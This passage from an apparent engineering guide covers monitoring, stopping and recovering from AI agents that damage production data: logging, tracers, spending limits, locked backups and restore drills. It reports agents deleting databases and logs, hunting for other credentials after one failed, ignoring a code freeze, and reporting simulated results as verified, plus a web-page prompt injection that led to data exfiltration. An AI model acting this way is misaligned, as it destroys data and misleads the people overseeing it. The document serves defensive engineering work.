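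- **Compensable:** write and test the reversing action before giving the agent permission. Give each action a key, record it outside the checkpoint, and limit how many the agent can perform in a day.
- **Irreversible:** hold the action until a fixed check or a person has approved its exact content. If the task doesn't need the action, refuse it.

An action can move to a worse class as time passes. At 14:05 the company can restore a wrongly cancelled booking by changing one database row. By 16:00 another guest may have paid for the cottage, and one of the two guests will have to agree to move. The reversing action should therefore run only if a condition holds, in this case that the cottage is still free.

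Irreversible actions aren't always worth having a person check. Suppose the refund agent sends 20 refunds a day, averaging $180, and one in 200 is wrong. Those errors cost about $6,600 a year. Having an employee who costs $40 an hour spend two minutes checking each refund would cost about $9,700 a year and still miss some errors. The company could instead have a person approve large refunds and let the agent send up to 40 small ones a day after the broker's lookup. At the average amount, this limit would cap a day's losses at $7,200, whereas an agent with a faulty rule and no limit could refund thousands of guests overnight.

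### When data leaves the company

Unlike the other irreversible actions, disclosure doesn't require the agent to change anything. As soon as the agent reads a guest's address, the harness has sent a copy to the model's provider. Restoring the sandbox doesn't delete that copy. A system that classifies only writes as risky would miss this disclosure.

Data can also leave in a form that a simple filter doesn't recognise. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is normal for the job. A filter that searches outgoing text for the exact key would miss an encoded or reworded version. Cordon can catch it because it records what each action is based on, and the message depends on a result that contained a secret. This approach is harder to apply to guests'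 data, because almost everything a refund agent writes depends on some guest's record, and blocking all of it would leave the agent unable to work.

The company's options after a leak depend on what leaked. It can replace a password or an API key within minutes, which makes the old one useless, but it must still find out whether anyone used the old one before then. If a guest's name, home address or travel dates leak, the company can only inform the guest, ask the recipient to delete the data and pay for the consequences, which is why leaks count towards R in the cost formula.

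The rule for personal data therefore has to apply before the agent reads the data. The refund agent needs a cancellation number and an amount, and the broker already looks up the amount. For the email, the agent can choose a template and pass on the cancellation number, and the company's mail program can fill in the guest's name and address outside the runtime. The agent then never receives the contact details, so it can't reveal them through a later mistake.

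## Monitoring the runtime and stopping a run

The broker's record covers only payments and messages. To reconstruct a whole run, an engineer needs a record of everything the agent did, from its first query to its last tool call. The company can also use that record to trigger alarms and limits that stop a run before it does more damage.

### What to record

Someone who reads the record the next day should be able to tell which agent acted, on whose behalf, on which system and with what effect. The table shows the entry the booking company would want for the mistaken delete. The last column gives the matching field from *Gen AI* by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data so that different tools can exchange it.

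| What to record | Entry for the mistaken delete | OpenTelemetry field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The exact model that replied | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Agent and image version | Version of the agent's instructions; digest of the sandbox image | `gen_ai.agent.version`; none for the image |
| Tool call | `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE customer_id IS NULL` | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
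| Identity | Session 5127, account `agent_maint`, the engineer who asked | `gen_ai.conversation.id`; none for the account or engineer |
| Target | Bookings table, production | None |
| Result | `DELETE 60200`, no error | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Data changed | The 60,200 booking numbers | None |
| Resources used | Tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and time | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |

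"None" means the generative AI list has no such field. OpenTelemetry has separate lists for containers and databases, and the company can add its own fields. The proxy can get the booking numbers by adding `RETURNING id` to the statement, which makes PostgreSQL return the ids of the rows it deleted. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* objects that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. The company therefore also records the engineer's name and the permission rule that allowed the call.

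OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a run as a tree of spans, with the agent's span at the top and one below it for each model query and tool call. By default, the spans leave out prompts, tool arguments and results because these may contain sensitive data, so the mistaken delete would appear as a successful database call, without the statement or the number of rows. The operator has to turn on recording of this content. For production, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends storing it separately, under its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the span.

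The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. One token-count field has already changed from `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` to `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`. A spending alarm that reads the old name could stop working after an upgrade without anyone noticing, so the company should test its alarms after every upgrade.

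A run's log should include more than tool calls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds incoming messages, permission checks, uses of credentials and changes to the agent's memory. The log should also include refused requests, since a series of refusals may mean that the agent is looking for another way to get access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The logged reasoning can help an engineer find where a wrong idea began, but the engineer should check it against the tool results.

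### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Most agents keep their log in a plain file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. An agent can also destroy logs by following instructions. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

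The booking company keeps its log on the harness's server, outside the sandbox. The log is append-only, so the harness and the proxy can add entries but can't change or delete them. Each entry can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry, to reveal tampering. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. The company should copy the latest hash to another system every few minutes, because someone who controls the whole log could otherwise alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes.

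A hash chain can't reveal an event that never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a hash-chained log and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The company can reduce this gap by having the proxy log each call before forwarding it, and refuse the call if the write fails. If the log goes down, the agent's work on production then stops, which is better than letting it continue unrecorded.

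The log should also keep whatever the harness removes from a long conversation, as the session log in Anthropic's hosted service does. If the company logs the exact input to each query, an engineer can check whether a restriction from the start of the run was still in the input when the agent broke it.

A complete log is a target for thieves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that it may contain personal data and details of access tokens. The company should let only a few people read the stored content and delete it after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, but keep the times, identities and operations for longer.

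### Joining the agent's log to the others

PostgreSQL and the cloud provider keep their own logs, which an engineer has to match to the right run. PostgreSQL can record that `agent_maint` deleted rows at 14:00, but two sessions may have been using that account. To distinguish them, the proxy can set the connection's `application_name` to the session ID, which PostgreSQL can print on every log line. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, similarly suggests passing the conversation ID into each tool that accepts it. For the cloud account, the proxy can request temporary credentials with the session ID in their name.

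Comparing the logs can also reveal access that bypasses the proxy. If the PostgreSQL log shows a change by `agent_maint` and the proxy log has no matching call, some program has used the account directly. Cloud logs can arrive several minutes late, so they are better for this kind of check than for urgent alarms.

### What happens below a tool call

If the agent runs a shell script, the harness logs one tool call, but the script may start ten other programs. A system-level tracer records what those programs do. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tracer built on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel. It works in four steps:

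1. One eBPF program reads the agent's traffic with the model at the point where the encryption library handles it as plain text.
2. A second records new processes, opened files and network connections, keeping only those of the agent and its descendants.
3. AgentSight links each model reply to the events that follow. It looks for processes that the agent started, events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and file names or commands that appear in both.
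4. A second language model reads the combined record and explains anything suspicious.

In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. AgentSight slowed three development tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average, with each task run three times. The paper reports case studies but no false-alarm rate.

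AgentSight can miss actions that happen later or in another process tree. For example, an agent may save a script that a scheduler, not the agent, starts at midnight. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling files and connections with the original model query that led to them. A program that later uses one of those files inherits its label.

*AgentSpy* (2026) applies fixed rules to system calls instead of asking a second model. It cites a case OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the right data locally but uploaded it to a public website just to get an address it could cite. A rule that reports any connection to an unapproved site would catch this from a single system call.

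The booking company would have to run such a tracer inside the microVM, because the host doesn't see the guest's system calls. An agent that gained control of the guest kernel could switch the tracer off, so the tracer should send its events out of the microVM immediately. The harness is on another server, so the company also has to match model replies to system events by session ID. None of this would have recorded the mistaken delete, which happened outside the sandbox.

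### Evidence that agents overlook

Good records are useful only if someone or something acts on them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded where the first relevant error entered, whether later evidence contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

Half the errors in the larger of the two collections occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), a message or result contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified.

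An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

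The study also found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter ended the run with an error. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A log of agent messages alone could hide this fault, so the booking company's log should record whether each message came from the model or the harness.

These figures have serious limits. A language model, Claude, read and classified every run, and no person checked a sample of its judgements. In the 88 runs that people had already labelled, Claude placed the first error within one step of the human label 59% of the time. Claude also knew, when reading each run, that it had failed, which makes contradicting evidence easier to recognise. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched an outside or shared system, and no run changed one, so the study provides little evidence about damaged databases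 or mistaken payments.

According to Wang and colleagues, an independent reviewer that reads the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but they didn't rerun any with such a reviewer. The idea is still sensible, since a program at the booking company could compare the agent's stated aim of removing 200 test bookings with the 60,200 rows its database statement matches. But because the study contains only failed runs, it can't show how often a reviewer would flag a correct run.

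### How many alarms are real

False alarms matter because harmful calls are rare. Suppose the booking company expands to 50 runs a day with 200 tool calls each, or 10,000 calls a day, and one of those calls is harmful. Its detector flags 95% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones.

On an average day it raises 0.95 real alarms and 99.99 false ones (9,999 × 0.01), so only about 1 in 100 alarms is real (0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.9%).

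Suppose the detector checks only the 200 calls that delete something, and the harmful call is among them. False alarms fall to 199 × 0.01, or 1.99 a day. The share of alarms that are real rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1.99), or 32%.

| | All 10,000 calls | The 200 deletion calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real alarms a day | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False alarms a day | 99.99 | 1.99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 3 |
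| Staff time at five minutes an alarm | 8.4 hours | 15 minutes |

A detector that recognised every harmful call would hardly change the first column. To get the same 1 in 3 while checking all calls, the company would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 harmless calls to about one in 5,000.

A detector that checks only some calls will miss any harmful call outside that group. For example, one that checks only deletions will miss an `UPDATE` that marks every booking as cancelled. The company should therefore choose which calls to check by their possible effect, so that large updates, refunds and permission changes are included, and log the others for later review.

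One harmful call a day is also far more than the company expects, since its cost estimate assumed one damaging error every two years. At that rate, even the detector that checks only deletions would raise about 1,460 false alarms for each real one, and staff would stop reading them long before the real one arrived. A rule based on an exact fact, such as "more than 50 bookings", is a better reason to wake an engineer at night. It can still flag a legitimate bulk change, but such changes are rare and the engineer often knows about them in advance.

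### Why an alert is too slow

An engineer receives an alert only after the call has happened. PocketOS lost its volume in nine seconds, less time than an engineer needs to pick up a phone and read a message. To prevent such a deletion, the proxy has to hold the call until it has been checked.

Holding calls makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one interrupts the agent's work. If the detector checked every call, about 87% of the 200-call runs would have at least one false interruption, assuming its errors are independent. If it checked only the four deletions in an average run, about 4% would. It is therefore practical for the company to hold deletions automatically, but not every call.

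Alerts still help when damage builds up slowly. After the mistaken delete, an engineer alerted at 14:01 could have closed the site before most of the double bookings happened.

### Spending and time limits

Some failures consist of steps that are harmless individually but waste resources as they add up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until they strain the system. In another of the *AgentSight* tests, a research agent called a search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error and repeated the same call.

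Suppose such a loop starts at the booking company at 18:00. Every five seconds, the agent makes a call and sends 100,000 tokens of conversation to the model. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the loop costs $72 an hour, or about $1,000 by 08:00. A $30 limit would stop it within 25 minutes.

The company sets several limits for each run, because each catches a different failure:

| Limit | Value | What it stops |
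| --- | --- | --- |
| Model spending | $30 | Long, expensive loops |
| Elapsed time | 90 minutes | Runs that staff have forgotten |
| Tool calls | 600 | Fast loops of cheap calls |
| Identical failed calls | 3 in a row | An agent that repeats the same mistake |
| Calls without progress | 40 | An agent that varies its mistake or only waits |

The last limit needs a measure of progress, such as a newly passing test or an edited file. An agent that rewords each attempt would avoid the limit on identical calls. Wang and colleagues describe a run, from outside their sample, in which an agent sent its question to the wrong coworker and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The researchers judged that rules for detecting a stalled run would have caught the error in 40% of the 95 runs.

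The harness's server should count spending, since it holds the model API key and the agent can't change its count. If the agent starts sub-agents, they must all share one budget, or ten sub-agents with $30 each could spend $300. OpenTelemetry's input-token field already includes tokens that the provider reads from a cache, so adding the separate cache field would count those tokens twice and stop some runs too early.

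These limits do almost nothing to stop a single destructive call, because it costs a few cents and can come in the first minute. The limit on how many bookings an agent may change covers that case.

### Stopping a run in the right order

When a limit or an alarm goes off, the company can pause the session automatically, because a false alarm then costs only a few minutes of the agent's time. If the engineer on duty finds that the alarm is real, the rest of the procedure follows in this order:

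1. **Halt new calls.** The proxy refuses every request from the session, the harness stops querying the model, and the host pauses the microVM, which also freezes any programs the agent left running. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, as Lemkin's code freeze showed. The engineer must also look for statements still running in PostgreSQL. Cancelling a delete before it commits leaves the rows in place, though one of 60,200 rows would probably finish too quickly.
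2. **Revoke credentials.** The engineer disables the session's token and the accounts it used, along with any other secret the agent could have read. Disabling a PostgreSQL account doesn't close its open connections, so the engineer has to end those separately. Some temporary cloud credentials work until they expire, in which case the engineer removes the permissions of the identity behind them.
3. **Preserve evidence.** The engineer saves the microVM's memory and disk, the conversation, and the proxy, database and cloud logs. A hosting service such as AgentCore may destroy an idle session within minutes, so its customers have to copy the files out before then.
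4. **Find what changed.** The engineer lists every write in the proxy's log, compares the runtime with its known state to find new jobs or settings, and checks the broker's record for payments and messages. The search should start at the beginning of the run, since the first error is often much older than the alarm. The result tells the company which restore point to use.

The engineer halts the agent before revoking its credentials because a running agent may react to a failed credential by looking for another, as the PocketOS agent did. The engineer revokes credentials before collecting evidence because halting the agent can miss something, such as a script it left on another server that may still have a working password and can do more damage while the engineer copies logs. The engineer saves the evidence before investigating because opening files and restarting programs can change it.

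How quickly a session can be stopped depends partly on who is allowed to stop it, so the engineer on duty should be able to do so without asking a manager. The company should rehearse the procedure with a harmless agent that starts a background program to add a line to a file on another server every second. If the file is still growing after the second step, the procedure has failed to stop a process or revoke a credential.

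## Making backups the agent cannot destroy, and testing the restore

After an engineer has stopped the agent and found what it changed, the company needs a copy of the data from before the error. It must be a copy the agent could not have damaged, and staff must be able to restore a working database from it.

### Which copies survive which loss

Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects its users' data, describes replication as a common but flawed substitute for backups, because a mistaken deletion spreads to every replica.

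A snapshot stored on the database's own volume keeps the old data after a wrong SQL statement, but deleting the volume also deletes the snapshot, as happened with PocketOS's visible backups.

The table shows which copies the booking company could still use after four kinds of loss.

| Copy | Wrong SQL statement | Deleted volume | Loss of the production account | Loss of every account with the provider |
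| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replica on its own volume | No | Yes | No | No |
| Snapshot on the database's volume | Yes | No | No | No |
| Backup elsewhere in the production account | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Locked backup in a separate account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second copy with another provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A single bug can also destroy several copies if they share software. Google gives the example of a database export saved on the same file system as the database, where one file system bug can ruin both. In 2011 Gmail lost data that its internal copies could not bring back, and Google restored it from tape.

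The booking company therefore copies the database's files every night, and once a week it exports the contents with `pg_dump` and stores the export with another provider. If the database files were damaged, the nightly copy could be damaged too, but the export would often fail with an error.

### Keeping the backup out of reach

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote its backup advice for ransomware victims, but it applies equally to agents' mistakes. One measure in its *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* is to refuse destructive requests from every customer account, including those used by administrators and backup programs. If the customer has a good reason to delete a backup early, someone has to authorise it through a separate channel agreed beforehand.

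The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* sets a similar rule in stages. At the first level, ordinary accounts can't change or delete backups. At the second, privileged accounts can't either, except those of backup administrators. At the third, the Directorate's *Regular backups* also bars backup administrators from changing or deleting a backup until its retention period ends. The booking company needs the third level, because an agent might find an administrator's token in an old script.

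It keeps its backups in a cloud account that it uses for nothing else, with these permissions:

| Identity | Can do | Can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the agent's accounts | Nothing | Everything |
| Production database server | Add new files | Read, change or delete files |
| Restore account, with its credentials in a safe | Read files | Add, change or delete files |
| Backup administrator | Change schedules; extend retention | Delete a file or shorten its retention |

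The database server's credential needs the most care. PostgreSQL runs the upload command as the same operating-system user as the database itself, so an attacker who takes over the database server can also use the credential. If the credential only allows uploads, the attacker could add useless files but not remove good ones.

### Retention that nobody can shorten

The company stores its backups in S3, AWS's file storage service, and locks them with Object Lock, which AWS describes in *Locking objects with Object Lock*. In compliance mode, no user can delete or overwrite a locked version of a file or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, who otherwise controls the whole account. Governance mode is weaker because users with a special permission can bypass it. AWS's web console requests the bypass by default, so an administrator with that permission can delete a locked backup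 without explicitly requesting the bypass. Governance mode is useful for testing a retention period first, because the company can't correct a mistake in compliance mode, such as typing 90 years instead of 90 days.

The lock leaves several gaps that the company has to close itself:

- An upload can carry its own retention period, which overrides the bucket's default. The company doesn't let the database server set one, and it adds a minimum to the bucket's access policy.
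- A delete request that names no version succeeds even on a locked file. S3 reports success and hides the file behind a delete marker. The locked version is still there, but a restore script that lists only current files will find nothing.
- An upload with the same name as an existing backup creates a newer version. The restore script must be able to choose an older one.
- Closing the AWS account deletes locked files too. This is one reason for a second copy with another provider.
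- A backup is useless if someone deletes its encryption key. The NCSC suggests keeping a copy of the master key on paper in a safe.

The NCSC also advises keeping backups for a fixed time instead of a fixed number of them. If the company kept only the latest 30, a faulty program that made 30 backups in an hour would replace every good one.

The backup account should raise an alarm when backups stop, or when someone tries to delete many files or change the retention period, even if the attempt fails. The alarm should go to a phone or mailbox that works when the company's own systems are down.

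### Restoring to just before the delete

A nightly backup alone would return the database to 02:00. Point-in-time recovery can return it to any moment since then, because PostgreSQL records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how to combine this log with a copy of the files, called a base backup. Recovery starts from the base backup and replays the logged changes in order up to the chosen time.

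The log has to be in the backup account before anything goes wrong. PostgreSQL divides it into 16 MB segments and normally uploads each one when it is full, which could take hours on a quiet night. The company therefore sets PostgreSQL to upload a segment after five minutes even if it isn't full. A nearly empty segment takes as much space as a full one, so uploading every five minutes can use 4.6 GB a day before compression, and uploading every minute could use 23 GB.

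Suppose the company has this archive when the agent deletes the 60,200 bookings. The delete takes effect at 14:00:07, and an alarm reaches an engineer at 14:15.

1. The engineer closes the booking site, halts the agent and has PostgreSQL upload the current log segment. The archive is now complete up to 14:15.
2. On a new server with no connection to production, the engineer copies in the 02:00 base backup. It finished at 02:20. The base backup must have finished before the time the engineer wants to return to.
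3. The engineer tells PostgreSQL where to find the archived log and sets the stopping time to 14:00:07. By default, PostgreSQL includes a transaction that matches the stopping time exactly. According to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL's settings, turning off `recovery_target_inclusive` makes it stop just before that transaction.
4. The engineer blocks ordinary users and starts the server, which repeats almost 12 hours of changes and then pauses.
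5. The engineer checks that the guest bookings are there and that the newest booking is from just before 14:00:07. If PostgreSQL stopped too early, the engineer can set a later time and continue, as postgresqlco.nf's *recovery target action* explains. If it went too far, the engineer has to start again from the base backup.
6. The engineer copies the 60,000 real bookings back into the production database, leaves out the 200 test bookings, and reopens the site.

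The exact commit time can be hard to find, so setting the stopping time one second earlier is safer. This is unlikely to lose a booking, since at 50 bookings an hour the chance that a guest booked during that second is about 1 in 70. PostgreSQL can also stop at a named restore point, a label an administrator has put in the log. The company's proxy could add one before every bulk change an engineer approves.

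In this case the company loses no bookings, because the production server still works and holds the dozen or so that guests made between 14:00 and 14:15. If the agent had deleted the server's volume, the company would have lost everything since the last upload, normally up to five minutes of data. The loss can be larger if uploads have been failing, because PostgreSQL keeps the segments on that same volume while it retries. If they fill the volume, the database shuts down. The company therefore needs an alarm on the age of the newest uploaded segment.

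Point-in-time recovery restores every database on the server together, so an engineer can't restore only the bookings table. It also leaves out the server's configuration files, which need their own backup. Recovery can't start from the weekly `pg_dump` export because the export doesn't contain enough information for PostgreSQL to apply the log.

### When nobody notices for 45 days

Staff notice within minutes when a quarter of all bookings disappear, but many errors are harder to notice. Google examined 19 of its data recoveries and found that the hardest involved small-scale corruption or deletion that engineers discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

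In February 2012, Google Music began using a new version of a program that removed tracks its users had deleted. The program also removed about 600,000 tracks that nobody had deleted, belonging to 21,000 users. Google discovered this a month later, when a user reported that some songs no longer played.

The booking company's agent can change at most 50 bookings a day without approval, which makes this kind of error more likely to spread slowly. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to standardise the number of guests in each booking. From 1 March it changes 40 bookings a day and wrongly leaves out the children. PostgreSQL accepts every change. On 15 April a family of five arrives at a cottage with three beds made up, and the company discovers that 1,800 bookings are wrong.

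If the company keeps backups for 30 days, the one from 1 March expired on 31 March. The oldest it still has is from 16 March, when 600 bookings were already wrong. All its backups may restore perfectly, but none has the right numbers for those 600. With 90-day retention, the 1 March backup lasts until 30 May, which leaves 45 days to investigate. Compliance mode also allows the company to extend the retention of the backups it needs.

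Backups therefore have to be kept for longer than it takes to discover and repair an error. Google reports that it learns of most account hijackings and data integrity problems within 60 days. For a small database, keeping 90 days of base backups and logs is reasonable.

The NCSC gives an example of a cheaper schedule, which keeps daily backups for a month and monthly backups for a year. Under this schedule, the booking company would still have a clean copy from 1 March. But it would have no clean copy of a booking made on 5 March and damaged on 8 March, because the daily backups and the log from that week would be gone.

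Finding errors sooner also helps. Gmail's developers run programs called validators every day to look for contradictions in its data, and they expect these to catch a damaging bug within 24 hours. Every night, the booking company could compare the number of guests in each booking with the number on the invoice. Google warns that engineers abandon validators that flag too many harmless changes, so the booking company should check only for errors that would seriously affect guests.

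Longer retention is worse for privacy, because a locked backup will contain a guest's data until the lock expires, even if the guest asks the company to delete it. The company should tell guests how long their data may stay in backups and keep a separate list of deletion requests, so that staff can repeat the deletions after a restore.

### Putting old values back without losing new ones

Returning the whole database to 1 March would lose 45 days of bookings, so the company has to restore only the guest numbers that the agent damaged, using each booking's value from just before the agent changed it.

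One restored copy can supply all the correct values. The engineer starts from the 1 March base backup and has PostgreSQL replay the log until just before the agent's first change. They then save the correct values for that day's 40 bookings, move the stopping time to just before the next day's changes and resume the replay. A script can handle the 45 stops needed to recover the correct value for every damaged booking.

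Guests and staff may have edited some of those bookings since, so the engineer compares the value before the agent's change, the value the agent wrote, and the value in production now.

| Booking | Before | Written by the agent | Now | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51877 | 5 guests | 3 | 3 | Put back 5 |
| 52040 | 4 guests | 2 | 6 | Keep 6, because someone has changed it since |
| 52316 | 4 guests | 2 | 2, new dates | Put back 4 and keep the new dates |

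The comparison has to cover each field separately, because copying the whole booking in the last row from the backup would restore its old dates too. The script should also pass any booking it can't classify, such as one whose current value is blank, to a person.

If the restored copy has to replace a lost production database, guests may have confirmation emails for bookings that the copy doesn't contain, and the database would give the same booking numbers to other guests. GitLab, which hosts code repositories, had this problem in 2017 and raised every counter in its restored database by 100,000 so that no number could be issued twice.

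### GitLab's five copies

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what happened when a company that kept several kinds of copies of its data needed one of them. No AI agent was involved. GitLab.com had a main database server and a replica, which fell behind that evening under heavy load. Engineers had to empty the replica and copy the database to it again, but the copying program seemed to hang. At about 23:30 an engineer went to empty the replica's data folder again and ran the command on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but it had already deleted around 300 GB.

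| Copy | What the engineers found |
| --- | --- |
| Replica | They had already emptied it |
| Daily `pg_dump` export to S3 | The storage bucket was empty |
| Disk snapshots by the cloud provider | GitLab had never turned them on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the staging database | Almost 24 hours old |
| Extra snapshot for staging | Six hours old |

The export had been failing because it ran a version of `pg_dump` made for PostgreSQL 9.2, while the database used 9.6. The program emailed a notice of each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked the required authentication.

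The six-hour-old snapshot existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a test. GitLab restored from it, but copying the data back took about 18 hours because staging used cheap, slow disks. GitLab also had to recover customers' webhooks (automatic messages to other systems) separately, because it removed them from every staging copy so that tests wouldn't trigger them. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, including at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

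GitLab concluded that the export was broken because nobody was responsible for testing it. It then began work on improvements that included assigning an owner for data durability and automating restore tests. It put recovery ahead of blocking dangerous commands, because a safer delete command would not protect against a failed disk or other ways to lose data.

### The restore drill

A drill at GitLab would have exposed the empty bucket, the slow disks and the missing webhooks before the company needed to do a real restore. In the booking company's drill, staff assume that the production volume disappeared at 14:00, so they can use only the backup account.

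1. **Create an isolated environment.** The new server has no route to production, the payment provider or the email service. Otherwise, the restored system might send old reminders or charge cards again. Staff also turn off scheduled jobs inside the database, which could include one that an agent left there.
2. **Restore the data.** Someone other than the author of the instructions follows them, using the restore account. Once a month the drill picks a random date from the past 90 days instead of the latest backup.
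3. **Check its integrity.** A script confirms that the database isn't empty, that the number of bookings is plausible, that each booking has a cottage, and that payments match a list from the provider.
4. **Test the application.** Staff start the version of the website that was in use at the restored time, since a newer version may expect columns that don't exist yet. They look up a booking, make a new one and cancel it. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise requires organisations to practise restoring data, applications and settings to a common point in time.
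5. **Compare the times with the targets.** The newest restored booking shows how much data the company would have lost, and a clock started at the beginning of the drill shows how long the restore took.
6. **Delete the environment.** It contains real guests' data. If any step failed, staff first save the logs.

Suppose the newest restored booking is from 13:56. The company would have lost four minutes of data, which meets its RPO of 15 minutes. The drill produces these times:

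| Step | Minutes after a 14:00 loss | Minutes after a loss just before 02:00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the server | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the base backup | 20 | 20 |
| Repeat the log | 24 | 48 |
| Check integrity | 10 | 10 |
| Test the application | 15 | 15 |
| Connect the website and reopen it | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 94 | 118 |

The company's RTO is two hours from the error. Detection is allotted 15 minutes, which leaves 105 for the restore. A restore after a loss at 14:00 meets the target, but a restore after a loss just before the next nightly backup misses it by 13 minutes, because PostgreSQL has to replay twice as much of the log. The company can fix this by taking a second base backup at 14:00 each day. It would not have found the problem if it had held all its drills in the morning.

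Google found that staff find manual restore drills tedious and hold them too rarely, so it recommends automating them and running them continuously. It also recommends an alarm that goes off when no report of success arrives. GitLab's system sent a message only when an export failed, so if that message was lost, the backup appeared to have worked. After losing his database, Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club introduced daily restore tests, as Chandler reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026).

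The booking company automates steps 1 to 6 and runs them every day. Every three months, staff do the whole drill by hand, because in a real incident a person has to choose the stopping time and decide whether to close the site.

### What a run of successful drills proves

Drills measure p, the chance in the cost formula that a restore fails. The chance that n drills in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p were 22% or more, the company would have at most about a 5% chance (0.78^12) of seeing 12 successes in a row. After 12 successes, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 22%. For n successes without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

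The next table puts these bounds into the formula with the company's improved figures, which are two hours of downtime and five minutes of lost data. An ordinary restore then costs about $4,042, a failed one costs $2 million, and damaging errors happen every two years on average:

E = 0.5 × [(1 − p) × $4,042 + p × $2,000,000]

| Successful drills, no failures | 95% upper bound on p | Expected yearly loss at that bound |
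| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 22.1% | $222,500 |
| 149 | 2.0% | $21,900 |
| 365 | 0.8% | $10,200 |
| 748 | 0.4% | $6,000 |

Twelve monthly drills are therefore weak evidence, consistent with a restore process that is nearly perfect or one that fails more than a fifth of the time. The company assumed a p of 2% when it calculated its recovery targets, and it needs 149 straight successes to support that assumption. To meet its limit of one unrecoverable loss in 500 years, it needs a p of 0.4%. Showing this takes 748 straight successes, or about two years of daily drills. A single failure raises the bound to about 34% for 12 drills and about 1.3% for 365.

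These bounds are valid only if the drills are independent and resemble a real incident. Daily drills are not fully independent, since they use the same script, account and software versions. A fault that appears only after a database upgrade can't show up in any of the 365 drills before the upgrade. The company should run several drills after each major change and give less weight to drills run before it.

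Real incidents are also harder than drills. Google Music's recovery began weeks after the company's annual disaster exercise, and the staff used a tool they had tested there. The recovery still took longer than the two days they had estimated, partly because a contractor left out 1,862 of the 5,337 tapes they had requested. About 161,000 tracks were not on tape because the faulty program had deleted them before Google backed them up. Google replaced most of these from the music store's own copies and had users' computers upload the rest again.

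Most importantly, ordinary drills don't measure how often an error destroys the backup itself. If one damaging error in 20 did, p could be as high as 5.8% even after 365 successful drills, and the expected yearly loss would be about $59,700 instead of $10,200.

The company needs a separate test of whether the agent can destroy backups. An engineer opens a session with the agent's real permissions and tries to delete a worthless test backup, shorten its retention period, disable its encryption key and stop the log uploads. The engineer then repeats the attempts with the database server's credentials and with a production administrator's. None of the attempts should destroy a backup. The database server's administrator may be able to stop the uploads, but doing so should set off the alarm. The same access rules produce the same result each time, so repeating this test daily adds little, but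 the company should run it again whenever it changes a permission.

### How drills reduce the failure rate

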